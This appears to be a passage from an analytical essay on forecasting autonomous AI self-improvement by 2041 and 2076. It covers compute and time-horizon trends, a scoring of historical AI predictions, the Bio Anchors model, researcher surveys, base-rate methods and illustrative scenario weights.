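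**Physics.** Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules (Landauer's limit). An H100 uses about 250 million times that much energy for each calculation. If a calculation involves erasing a thousand bits, efficiency could improve another 250,000-fold before reaching the limit, which would take about 37 years at 40% a year. Ordinary transistors will probably stop improving well before that, partly because much of the energy goes into moving data along wires. In principle, computers that never erase information could use less energy than the limit, but nobody has built a competitive one. Physical limits therefore allow plenty of improvement up to 2041 but will very likely constrain it before 2076, at least for chips of the present kind.

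Money and chip supply are likely to be the first limits to slow the growth of training compute, probably in the early 2030s. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year for five more years and 1.53-fold a year after that, it will be about 130,000 times today's level in 2041. If the 4.5-fold growth lasts only three years, it will be about 16,000 times today's level. The main uncertainty for 2041 is how long spending can keep outgrowing the economy.

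The forecast for 2076 depends more on whether chips keep improving. If the 1.53-fold growth continued until then, training compute would reach about 400 billion times today's level. If performance per dollar stopped improving in 2041 and only the economy grew after that, it would reach about 400,000 times today's level. The two forecasts differ by a factor of a million in 2076, though they are identical until 2041.

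### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizons. Their argument goes like this:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, so it grows with both training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
2. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take computing power. Because ideas get harder to find, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing too.
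3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates.
4. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If one halves, so does the other.

The second step leaves out research labour, whether human or AI, so it rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption. With human researchers included, halving the growth of computing power still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. This calculation doesn't cover the case in which AI does the research.

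As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained by the same method. Within each family, models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons nearly three times as long. This relationship held fairly well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, with some levelling off among the largest models.

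They then used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which its computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose time horizons double every four months for two years and every eight months after that. A milestone six doublings away still takes two years to reach, but one twelve doublings away takes six years instead of four.

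Progress has already been faster than this forecast predicted. In METR's new tests, the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the data Whitfill and colleagues used. At that pace, a one-month time horizon would arrive in 2027. A more pessimistic version of their model, in which extra computing power brings diminishing returns, predicted that even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years later than the trend implied.

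The faster growth also casts doubt on the fourth step. If time horizons can only grow in proportion to computing power, doubling their growth rate should have required training compute to grow about 20-fold a year, but it has grown about 5-fold. Something else must have contributed, such as better training methods, AI's help with research, or the change in METR's tasks. Computing power still matters, but a slowdown in its growth might slow AI progress less than the model implies.

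AI systems might still be able to do year-long tasks by 2041 even if progress slowed severely. If spending on training stopped outgrowing the economy tomorrow, training compute would grow only 1.53-fold a year. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every 13.5 months. Going from a week of work to a year takes between five and six doublings, so time horizons would reach a year in 2033. If the recent speed-up is temporary and the underlying doubling time is still seven months, the same slowdown would lengthen it to 26 months, and time horizons would reach a year in 2039. Both dates apply to the well-specified tasks that METR mostly uses, not to choosing research problems.

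## Checking how earlier long-range forecasts of machine intelligence fared

Old forecasts of machine intelligence are harder to check than old forecasts of chip prices, because most AI forecasters didn't say what would prove them right or wrong. But people have been making such forecasts since 1950, so many fifteen-year forecasts and a few fifty-year ones have reached their target dates.

### How to score an old forecast

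Old forecasts tend to circulate in simplified versions, such as "Turing said a computer would pass the Turing test by 2000". To score one properly, go back to the original and find four things:

1. The exact wording. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a separate prediction and not part of the test itself.
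2. The date. Turing wrote in 1950 and said "about fifty years".
3. The stated confidence. Turing wrote "I believe" and gave no probability, so we can't check his calibration (whether events he called 70% likely happened 70% of the time).
4. The test. It was a typed conversation, and the computer was to have a storage capacity of about a billion bits.

On balance, Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. No program could meet it in 2000. In the 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 stayed within Turing's limit of 70% correct identifications even without its persona, while ELIZA did not. Some models still passed when a later study extended the games to 15 minutes, though by a narrower margin. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that another team's attempt at the three-player game had the opposite outcome.

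Turing was right about the hardware, since an ordinary computer in 2000 could hold a billion bits in memory, but he underestimated how much memory a program would need. Llama 3.1, another model in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed.

The wording matters because Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. On BBC radio in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him when a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred, and Turing said at least 100 years. Both forecasts could prove reasonable.

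Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommend turning vague forecasts into checkable ones without weakening the ones you like or strengthening the ones you don't. A checkable version usually rules out less than the original seemed to. For example, a theorem that no intelligence can beat the average in every possible situation is compatible with a machine beating people in every situation people ever meet, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

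### Some famous forecasts

I. J. Good's forecast is the most relevant to self-improvement. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a probability just above one half is a fairly modest claim, so one failure isn't strong evidence against him as a forecaster.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines plainly could not do this by 1985, and they still cannot. Simon and Allen Newell had made narrower forecasts in 1958, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, nearly forty years after the forecast.

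The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast hardware and intelligence separately, which makes his record easier to learn from. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching a brain would take 10 trillion calculations a second, and that a $1,000 personal computer would reach this speed by 2030. Graphics cards costing about $700 reached it in 2017. He also expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038. That deadline has not passed, but computers with the power he thought would match a brain have been on sale for nine years without being as intelligent as a person.

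Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he made a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules much stricter than the test in Turing's forecast. Three judges interview each candidate for two hours, and the computer has to convince at least two of them that it is human, so games of five or fifteen minutes don't settle the bet. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Their median date for passing a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029.

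Kurzweil's forecast therefore looks much better than it did ten years ago, when most AI researchers expected human-level machines decades later than he did. His other forecasts have done less well. Armstrong had volunteers assess the forecasts Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, and they judged about 42% to be true or mostly true. Kurzweil's own figure for his forecasts for 2009 was 86%. His best-known forecast, of a "singularity" in 2045, is nearly impossible to score because he described machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

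Pessimists have also been badly wrong. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual wait divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell 1958, chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Simon 1965, any human work | 20 years | More than 61 years | More than 3 |
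| Good 1965, ultraintelligent machine | 35 years | More than 61 years | More than 1.7 |
| Turing 1950, five-minute game | 50 years | 75 years | 1.5 |
| Moravec 1988, cheap brain-equivalent hardware | 42 years | 29 years | 0.7 |
| Hut 1997, Go | 100 years | 19 years | 0.2 |

These forecasts are famous partly because they were striking, so the table can't tell us how large a typical error is.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

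Armstrong and Sotala tried to avoid this problem by using a database of 257 published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, and compared that year with the year the person made the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala found that about a third of expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed had given similar time frames. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the theory.

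Predicting machine intelligence in twenty years is convenient for the forecaster, because the date is close enough to matter but too far off to be proved wrong soon. If forecasters always say "twenty years", they will be wrong until about twenty years before machine intelligence arrives, and then they will be right. The clustering of forecasts around twenty years therefore shows that they contained little information, but not that the latest ones are false.

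The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how people had reached their predictions, such as by a model or by expert intuition. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared people by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
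|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to take up research on it, so the top row could reflect who enters the field rather than any special insight.

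The database also included duplicates, several predictions by the same people, and surveys of many researchers entered as single predictions, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. A more basic problem is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. When Donald Michie surveyed about sixty computer scientists in 1972, most expected human-level AI to take fifty years or longer. As a group, they were far less optimistic than Simon, and their answers have proved much more accurate.

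### The biological anchors model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. Her draft report forecasts transformative AI, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years. The calculation goes like this:

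1. Estimate how many calculations a second the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was 10^15, and she allowed 10^16 for a model of similar ability.
2. Estimate the size of the network. If each weight accounts for about 10 calculations a second, the model needs 10^15 weights, or about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains.
3. Estimate the training compute. This is the model's calculations per second, times the number of training examples, times the seconds of experience in each example. With 3 × 10^14 examples of about 30 seconds, it comes to about 10^32 calculations.
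4. Repeat this under other assumptions about what "training" a brain involves, and give each result a weight.
5. Project how much training compute the largest AI project could afford each year. This depends on algorithmic efficiency, chip prices and willingness to spend.
6. Compare the two, and work out the probability that a project could afford enough compute by a given year.

The third step is the most uncertain, because nobody knew how long the examples had to be. A model can find out at once whether it predicted the next word correctly, but it might take months to find out whether a business plan was any good. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the six alternatives, or "anchors", that Cotra used:

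| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's calculations from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
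| All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the last row, Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

In the fifth step, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. From 2025, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

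### What went wrong with the anchors

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency turned out to matter more to Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast than the model's strange-looking anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the model with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, and it grew about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

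GPT-3 took about 10^23 calculations to train, and the most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10^34. By a simplified calculation, closing that gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's related 2023 model, which added AI's help with research, gave a median of 2043. With the corrected growth rates, it gives 2030.

Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of image recognition. The computing power needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

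Critics noticed some of this early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though complicated, depended on just one or two trends, and pointed out that its figure for algorithmic progress had little support. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic efficiency wide enough to include threefold growth would have put much more probability on early dates.

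Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers use calculations so differently that you can't infer how many one needs from how many the other uses, and that a new approach to AI would probably make the figures irrelevant before 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the model on his blog Cold Takes, agreed that it "acts as if" people will build AI by brute-force training and that they probably won't. Astral Codex Ten replies that no new approach has displaced deep learning so far, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the model predicted.

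However, this post-mortem compares Cotra's forecast of 2050 with what people expect now. The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so the date hasn't been proved wrong. We can score only the forecast's inputs, and one of them was badly wrong.

Cotra revised her own view long before that. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She changed her forecast partly because of fast progress and partly because she had changed her mind about what AI would have to do. She had been picturing a system that could do nearly all scientific work, but now thought that automating AI research would be enough, because automation of other scientific work would soon follow.

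### How researchers' answers moved

AI Impacts has run large surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance:

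| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then became 13 years earlier within a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Many respondents had presumably not thought hard about the question until chatbots made it more concrete. A group with a well-founded estimate wouldn't normally change it that much in a year.

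The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be about the same. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at which the probability reaches a given level. A single year quoted from such a survey therefore leaves out decades of uncertainty that come from the wording rather than from technology.

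We won't be able to check these dates for a long time, but the 2016 survey also asked about smaller milestones. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022 or soon after. It took about six years instead of ten, so the forecast was too late, the opposite of Simon's error.

### A tripling of progress by 2029

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much closer to self-improvement: how likely was effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024? They surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

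A tripling in this sense would be very hard to reach. Effective compute that had been growing tenfold a year would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. With training compute growing fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 200-fold a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled makes the event more likely than it seemed in 2025, but the estimate covers one company, uses a different starting period, and is well short of a tripling.

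We won't learn much from the outcome about which group forecasts better. If the tripling happens, that will be modest evidence in favour of the experts, who gave it 2.5 times the probability the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, there will be hardly any evidence in favour of the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 92% compared with the experts' 80%. Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many such questions.

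The survey was more useful for showing what the two groups disagreed about. When asked to suppose that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would get that far in time. They also disagreed strongly about the effects on society if progress did triple.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that are coming due

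*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. It contains many forecasts with numbers and dates, so it is much easier to check than most predictions about AI.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where *AI 2027* forecast a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion.

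The 65% figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. The average across individual forecasts is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of those forecasts were about computing power. The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace in that graph but 104% of the pace in the corrected version.

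*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall figure at 70–90% as of August 2026. The scenario was also right that coding would be automated first, but wrong that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own work, but they published the individual results, and the scenario was always faster than Lifland's median forecast. The forecast date for the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, the hardest part to get right, hasn't arrived yet.

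FutureSearch, a group of forecasters who had expected slower progress, reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards its later dates during 2025 and then back to earlier ones in early 2026. In the 2026 move, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

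In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By early March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's new tests in November put the best models at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is above her first forecast and below her second. However, METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

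Cotra also chose ten milestones for 2026, five she thought 80% likely and five she thought 20% likely. If those probabilities were right, about four of the likelier five and one of the others should happen by the end of December. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports the results as of mid-August. AI had clearly reached two of the likelier milestones, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably reached a third. Of the less likely ones, it had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, but it was far from being able to organise a wedding. Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she expected, but the count so far is also about what well-calibrated forecasts would produce.

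One-year forecasts are often wrong too. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the one-year forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, people expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the result was 81%. AI companies' revenue was about twice what they expected.

### Forecasting 10 to 25 years ahead in other fields

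The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who held one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas. Most of the forecasts covered only a few years.

Tetlock and colleagues published a longer test in 2023, checking probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other well-informed people at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So forecasters can have some skill 25 years ahead, at least for things that change slowly and rarely. AI is changing quickly, so this result is hard to apply to it.

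In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from past forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Most were too vague to judge, hardly any included probabilities, and there was rarely a simple forecasting method to compare them with. Forecasters may still have skill, but no known track record would justify a confident forecast for 2041, let alone 2076.

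One of the better cases is Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002, a panel assembled by Richard Albright judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct and on time, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right. Forecasters in those fields could rely on steady trends in hardware, as AI forecasters do now, though in 1967 it was also fairly easy to think of uses for cheaper computers.

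### The errors that recur

Forecasters have repeatedly assumed that intelligence would arrive with the hardware. Turing and Moravec were roughly right, or too cautious, about computers, but too optimistic about what programs would do with them. Armstrong and Sotala describe this as confusing grind with insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Insight depends on ideas nobody has had. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, fourteen years after Armstrong and Sotala wrote. If AI systems can turn more insight into grind, forecasters could start to make the opposite error and allow too much time for ideas.

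Some forecasts made the opposite error and treated a slow or poorly measured rate of progress as fixed. Hut based his forecast for Go on the programs of 1997, and Cotra's model used one low figure for algorithmic progress. Both predicted dates that were too late. Cotra's error is more worrying because the model was careful, open about its weaknesses and right about much else.

A third error is misjudging what a milestone will show about a machine's other abilities. People once expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would be intelligent in many other ways, but the first one to do so wasn't. Models can now pass a five-minute Turing test and still fail to redo an experiment that a reviewer has called too weak. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict when machines will pass a test but be wrong by decades about when they will have the ability it was supposed to indicate.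 This matters for self-improvement because the milestones whose dates are easiest to forecast, such as time horizons and coding scores, don't directly measure research judgement.

Expertise does not reliably prevent forecasting errors. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The conference's organisers knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, and they hoped that ten people could make significant advances in one summer. Researchers in 2016 knew far more, but they expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay four years later than it actually could.

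Early forecasts of general machine intelligence were mostly too optimistic, and many forecasts since 2016 have been too pessimistic, particularly about language and mathematics. This record is a better reason to widen a forecast's range in both directions than to move it earlier or later, because correcting for the latest error can lead to the opposite one. A forecaster who pushed every date back after the failures of the 1960s would have been surprised by ChatGPT, and one who moved dates earlier after ChatGPT would have overestimated how well AI systems would perform on SWE-bench in 2025.

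## Building a forecast for 2041 and 2076

A forecast of machine self-improvement needs a question that somebody can settle later, a base rate, an assessment of the current evidence and a way to combine them. Writing down each number separately lets the forecaster find out later which ones, if any, were wrong.

### A question that somebody can settle

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing "much of the work" of successive improvements "with limited human direction". That is a fair description of the idea, but two well-informed people could look at Anthropic today and disagree about whether it has already happened. They would find it easier to agree on the answer to this:

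> By 31 December 2041, will AI systems have produced a new general-purpose model that is among the ten most capable in the world at the time, with no human technical work between the first instruction and the finished model? The new model must outperform its predecessor on private tests without using more training compute.

The question needs some rules:

- Technical work includes choosing data, writing or fixing code, judging experiments and picking the version to keep. People may write a one-page instruction, pay for the chips, keep them running and decide whether to release the model.
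- The AI systems may reuse code and data that people made earlier.
- Outside evaluators must confirm the result from the logs within two years. Otherwise the answer is no.

Without the limit on training compute, an agent could rerun the company's existing training program on more chips and get a better model without improving the method.

The outside evaluators are there because a company could do this in private. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

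Small changes of wording can change the answer. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. The essay first describes this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and later as a frontier model able to train one. Neither version requires anyone to let the system do it. If a company had such a system but kept its engineers doing the work for safety reasons, Clark's forecast would be right and the answer to the question above would still be no.

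| Wording | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| AI helps to make its successor | Already true |
| AI runs whole rounds of post-training, within limits set by people | Already true of a model with 30 billion weights |
| AI trains a small general-purpose model from start to finish | Clark expects this within a year or two |
| AI produces a leading model, as in the question above | The event to forecast |
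| AI does so three times in a row, each model better at making the next | Lower: a 50% chance of the first becomes 32% if each later step has an 80% chance |
| Progress keeps speeding up with human labour and computing power fixed | Lower still, and hard to settle, because no leading laboratory holds its computing power fixed |

A precise forecasting question can also miss the outcome it is meant to detect. One of Field and colleagues' participants, a forecasting researcher, described a similar problem with proposed legal limits on AI: "the more concrete your red line", the further it drifts from the danger behind it. If a question about self-improvement required that humans do no technical work, one engineer spending ten minutes checking each new model's settings would make the answer no, even though nearly everything that people hope or fear from self-improvement could have happened. A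 forecaster can guard against this by also asking, for example, whether human technical work on each new model has fallen below 1% of its present level.

### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster who knew only that nobody had succeeded so far could use the rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It works like this:

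1. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.
2. Before the first trial, count every value of that chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely.
3. After *n* failures, the chance of another failure next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).
4. Multiply these chances over the next *k* years. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1) as the chance of no success at all.

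AI research began in 1956, so about 70 years have passed without success. The chance of no success is 71/86 by 2041 and 71/121 by 2076, so the chance of success is 17% by 2041 and 41% by 2076.

The assumptions behind these figures are unreasonable, even though the figures themselves look reasonable. The rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial raises the ten-year chance to 99%. The results also depend heavily on the starting date. Someone could argue that no serious attempt was possible until about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting then, the same rule gives 36% by 2041 and 65% by 2076.

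*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) repairs the rule by choosing the chance of success in the first year instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. It forecasts AI that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, but the method also works for a closed loop. At Davidson's preferred setting for how much each failure counts, if the first-year chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* years without success the chance of success within *k* more years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

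| Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 70 failures | By 2041 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 17% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 8% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 4% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1% | 4% |

Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance is 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, based on comparisons with other kinds of achievement. For example, eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields did reach took a median of 75 years, and a notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The figure for conjectures also comes from a time when people had little help from AI in proving them.

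If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/370, because success that soon was unlikely anyway. The failures since 1956 are therefore not enough to justify thinking self-improvement very unlikely by 2041. That view also requires a reason to think the problem was extremely hard to begin with.

Davidson also counts trials by the growth of research work or computing power instead of by calendar years. Both have grown fast, so a recent year contains many more trials than a year in the 1960s. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research work and 15% with computing power. If spending on training stops outgrowing the economy in the early 2030s, training compute might double 17 times by 2041 but only about 21 more times by 2076. Counting by computing power would then put nearly half of the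 next fifty years' trials in the first fifteen.

Combining these methods, Davidson estimated a probability of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He deliberately left out how close current systems were to the goal. In 2021, he thought this made the near-term forecasts too high, because AI was so limited at the time. In 2026, it probably makes them too low, because AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. The base rate is most useful for scenarios in which recent progress does not lead to the goal.

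### What current forecasters were asked

The broadest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covered a harder event than a closed loop. In April and May 2026, a panel forecast whether and when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event counts only if most of the panel agree that such AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it happens by then, the expert median is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

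Multiplying by 80% to account for the assumption lowers the experts' figures to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability then reaches 50% in the late 2050s, rather than in 2050, the date people quote.

An AI system could take over AI research while still being poor at law or management, so the panel's dates are probably too late for the closed loop. The panel has also underestimated fast-moving benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. This error is still a reason to move the panel's near-term forecasts earlier, but it is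 a weaker reason to move a forecast about every occupation.

Field and colleagues' interviews from August and September 2025 help locate the disagreement, but they don't give a combined date or probability. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted came through workshops or personal contacts.

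Clark, like Anthropic, sees AI research as mostly engineering, and bases the 60% estimate on AI already being able to do much of that work. Clark gives only 30% for the end of 2027 because AI has not yet shown the kind of creativity that might be necessary. One benchmark in the essay is close to the event being forecast. It tests how much AI agents can raise small models' test scores by training them further. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, while versions made by company researchers scored 51%. The agents' results are impressive, but they cover only small models and one stage of training.

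The earliest dates come from extending the recent acceleration. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an intelligence explosion would come in three to four years on existing trends, or in one to two with an acceleration. In November, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

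A simple example shows how the dates get so close. Suppose progress already runs at twice the old pace, and each further year's worth, measured at the old pace, doubles the pace again. The first year's worth takes six months, the next three months, then six weeks, and the infinite series adds up to one year. If each year's worth raised the pace by only 40%, the series would add up to 21 months. Both versions assume that the loop can sustain itself, and the rough calibrations so far suggest that it can't yet.

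### Three scenarios

These forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would make little sense. A forecaster can instead use them to judge the chances of a few scenarios. The weights and annual chances below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Scenario | Weight | Annual chance of the event | By 2041 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop closes soon | 30% | 30% | 99.5% | 100% |
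| Progress is slow | 45% | 3% | 37% | 78% |
| Progress stalls, or people stop it | 25% | Davidson's base rate, about 1/370 | 4% | 12% |

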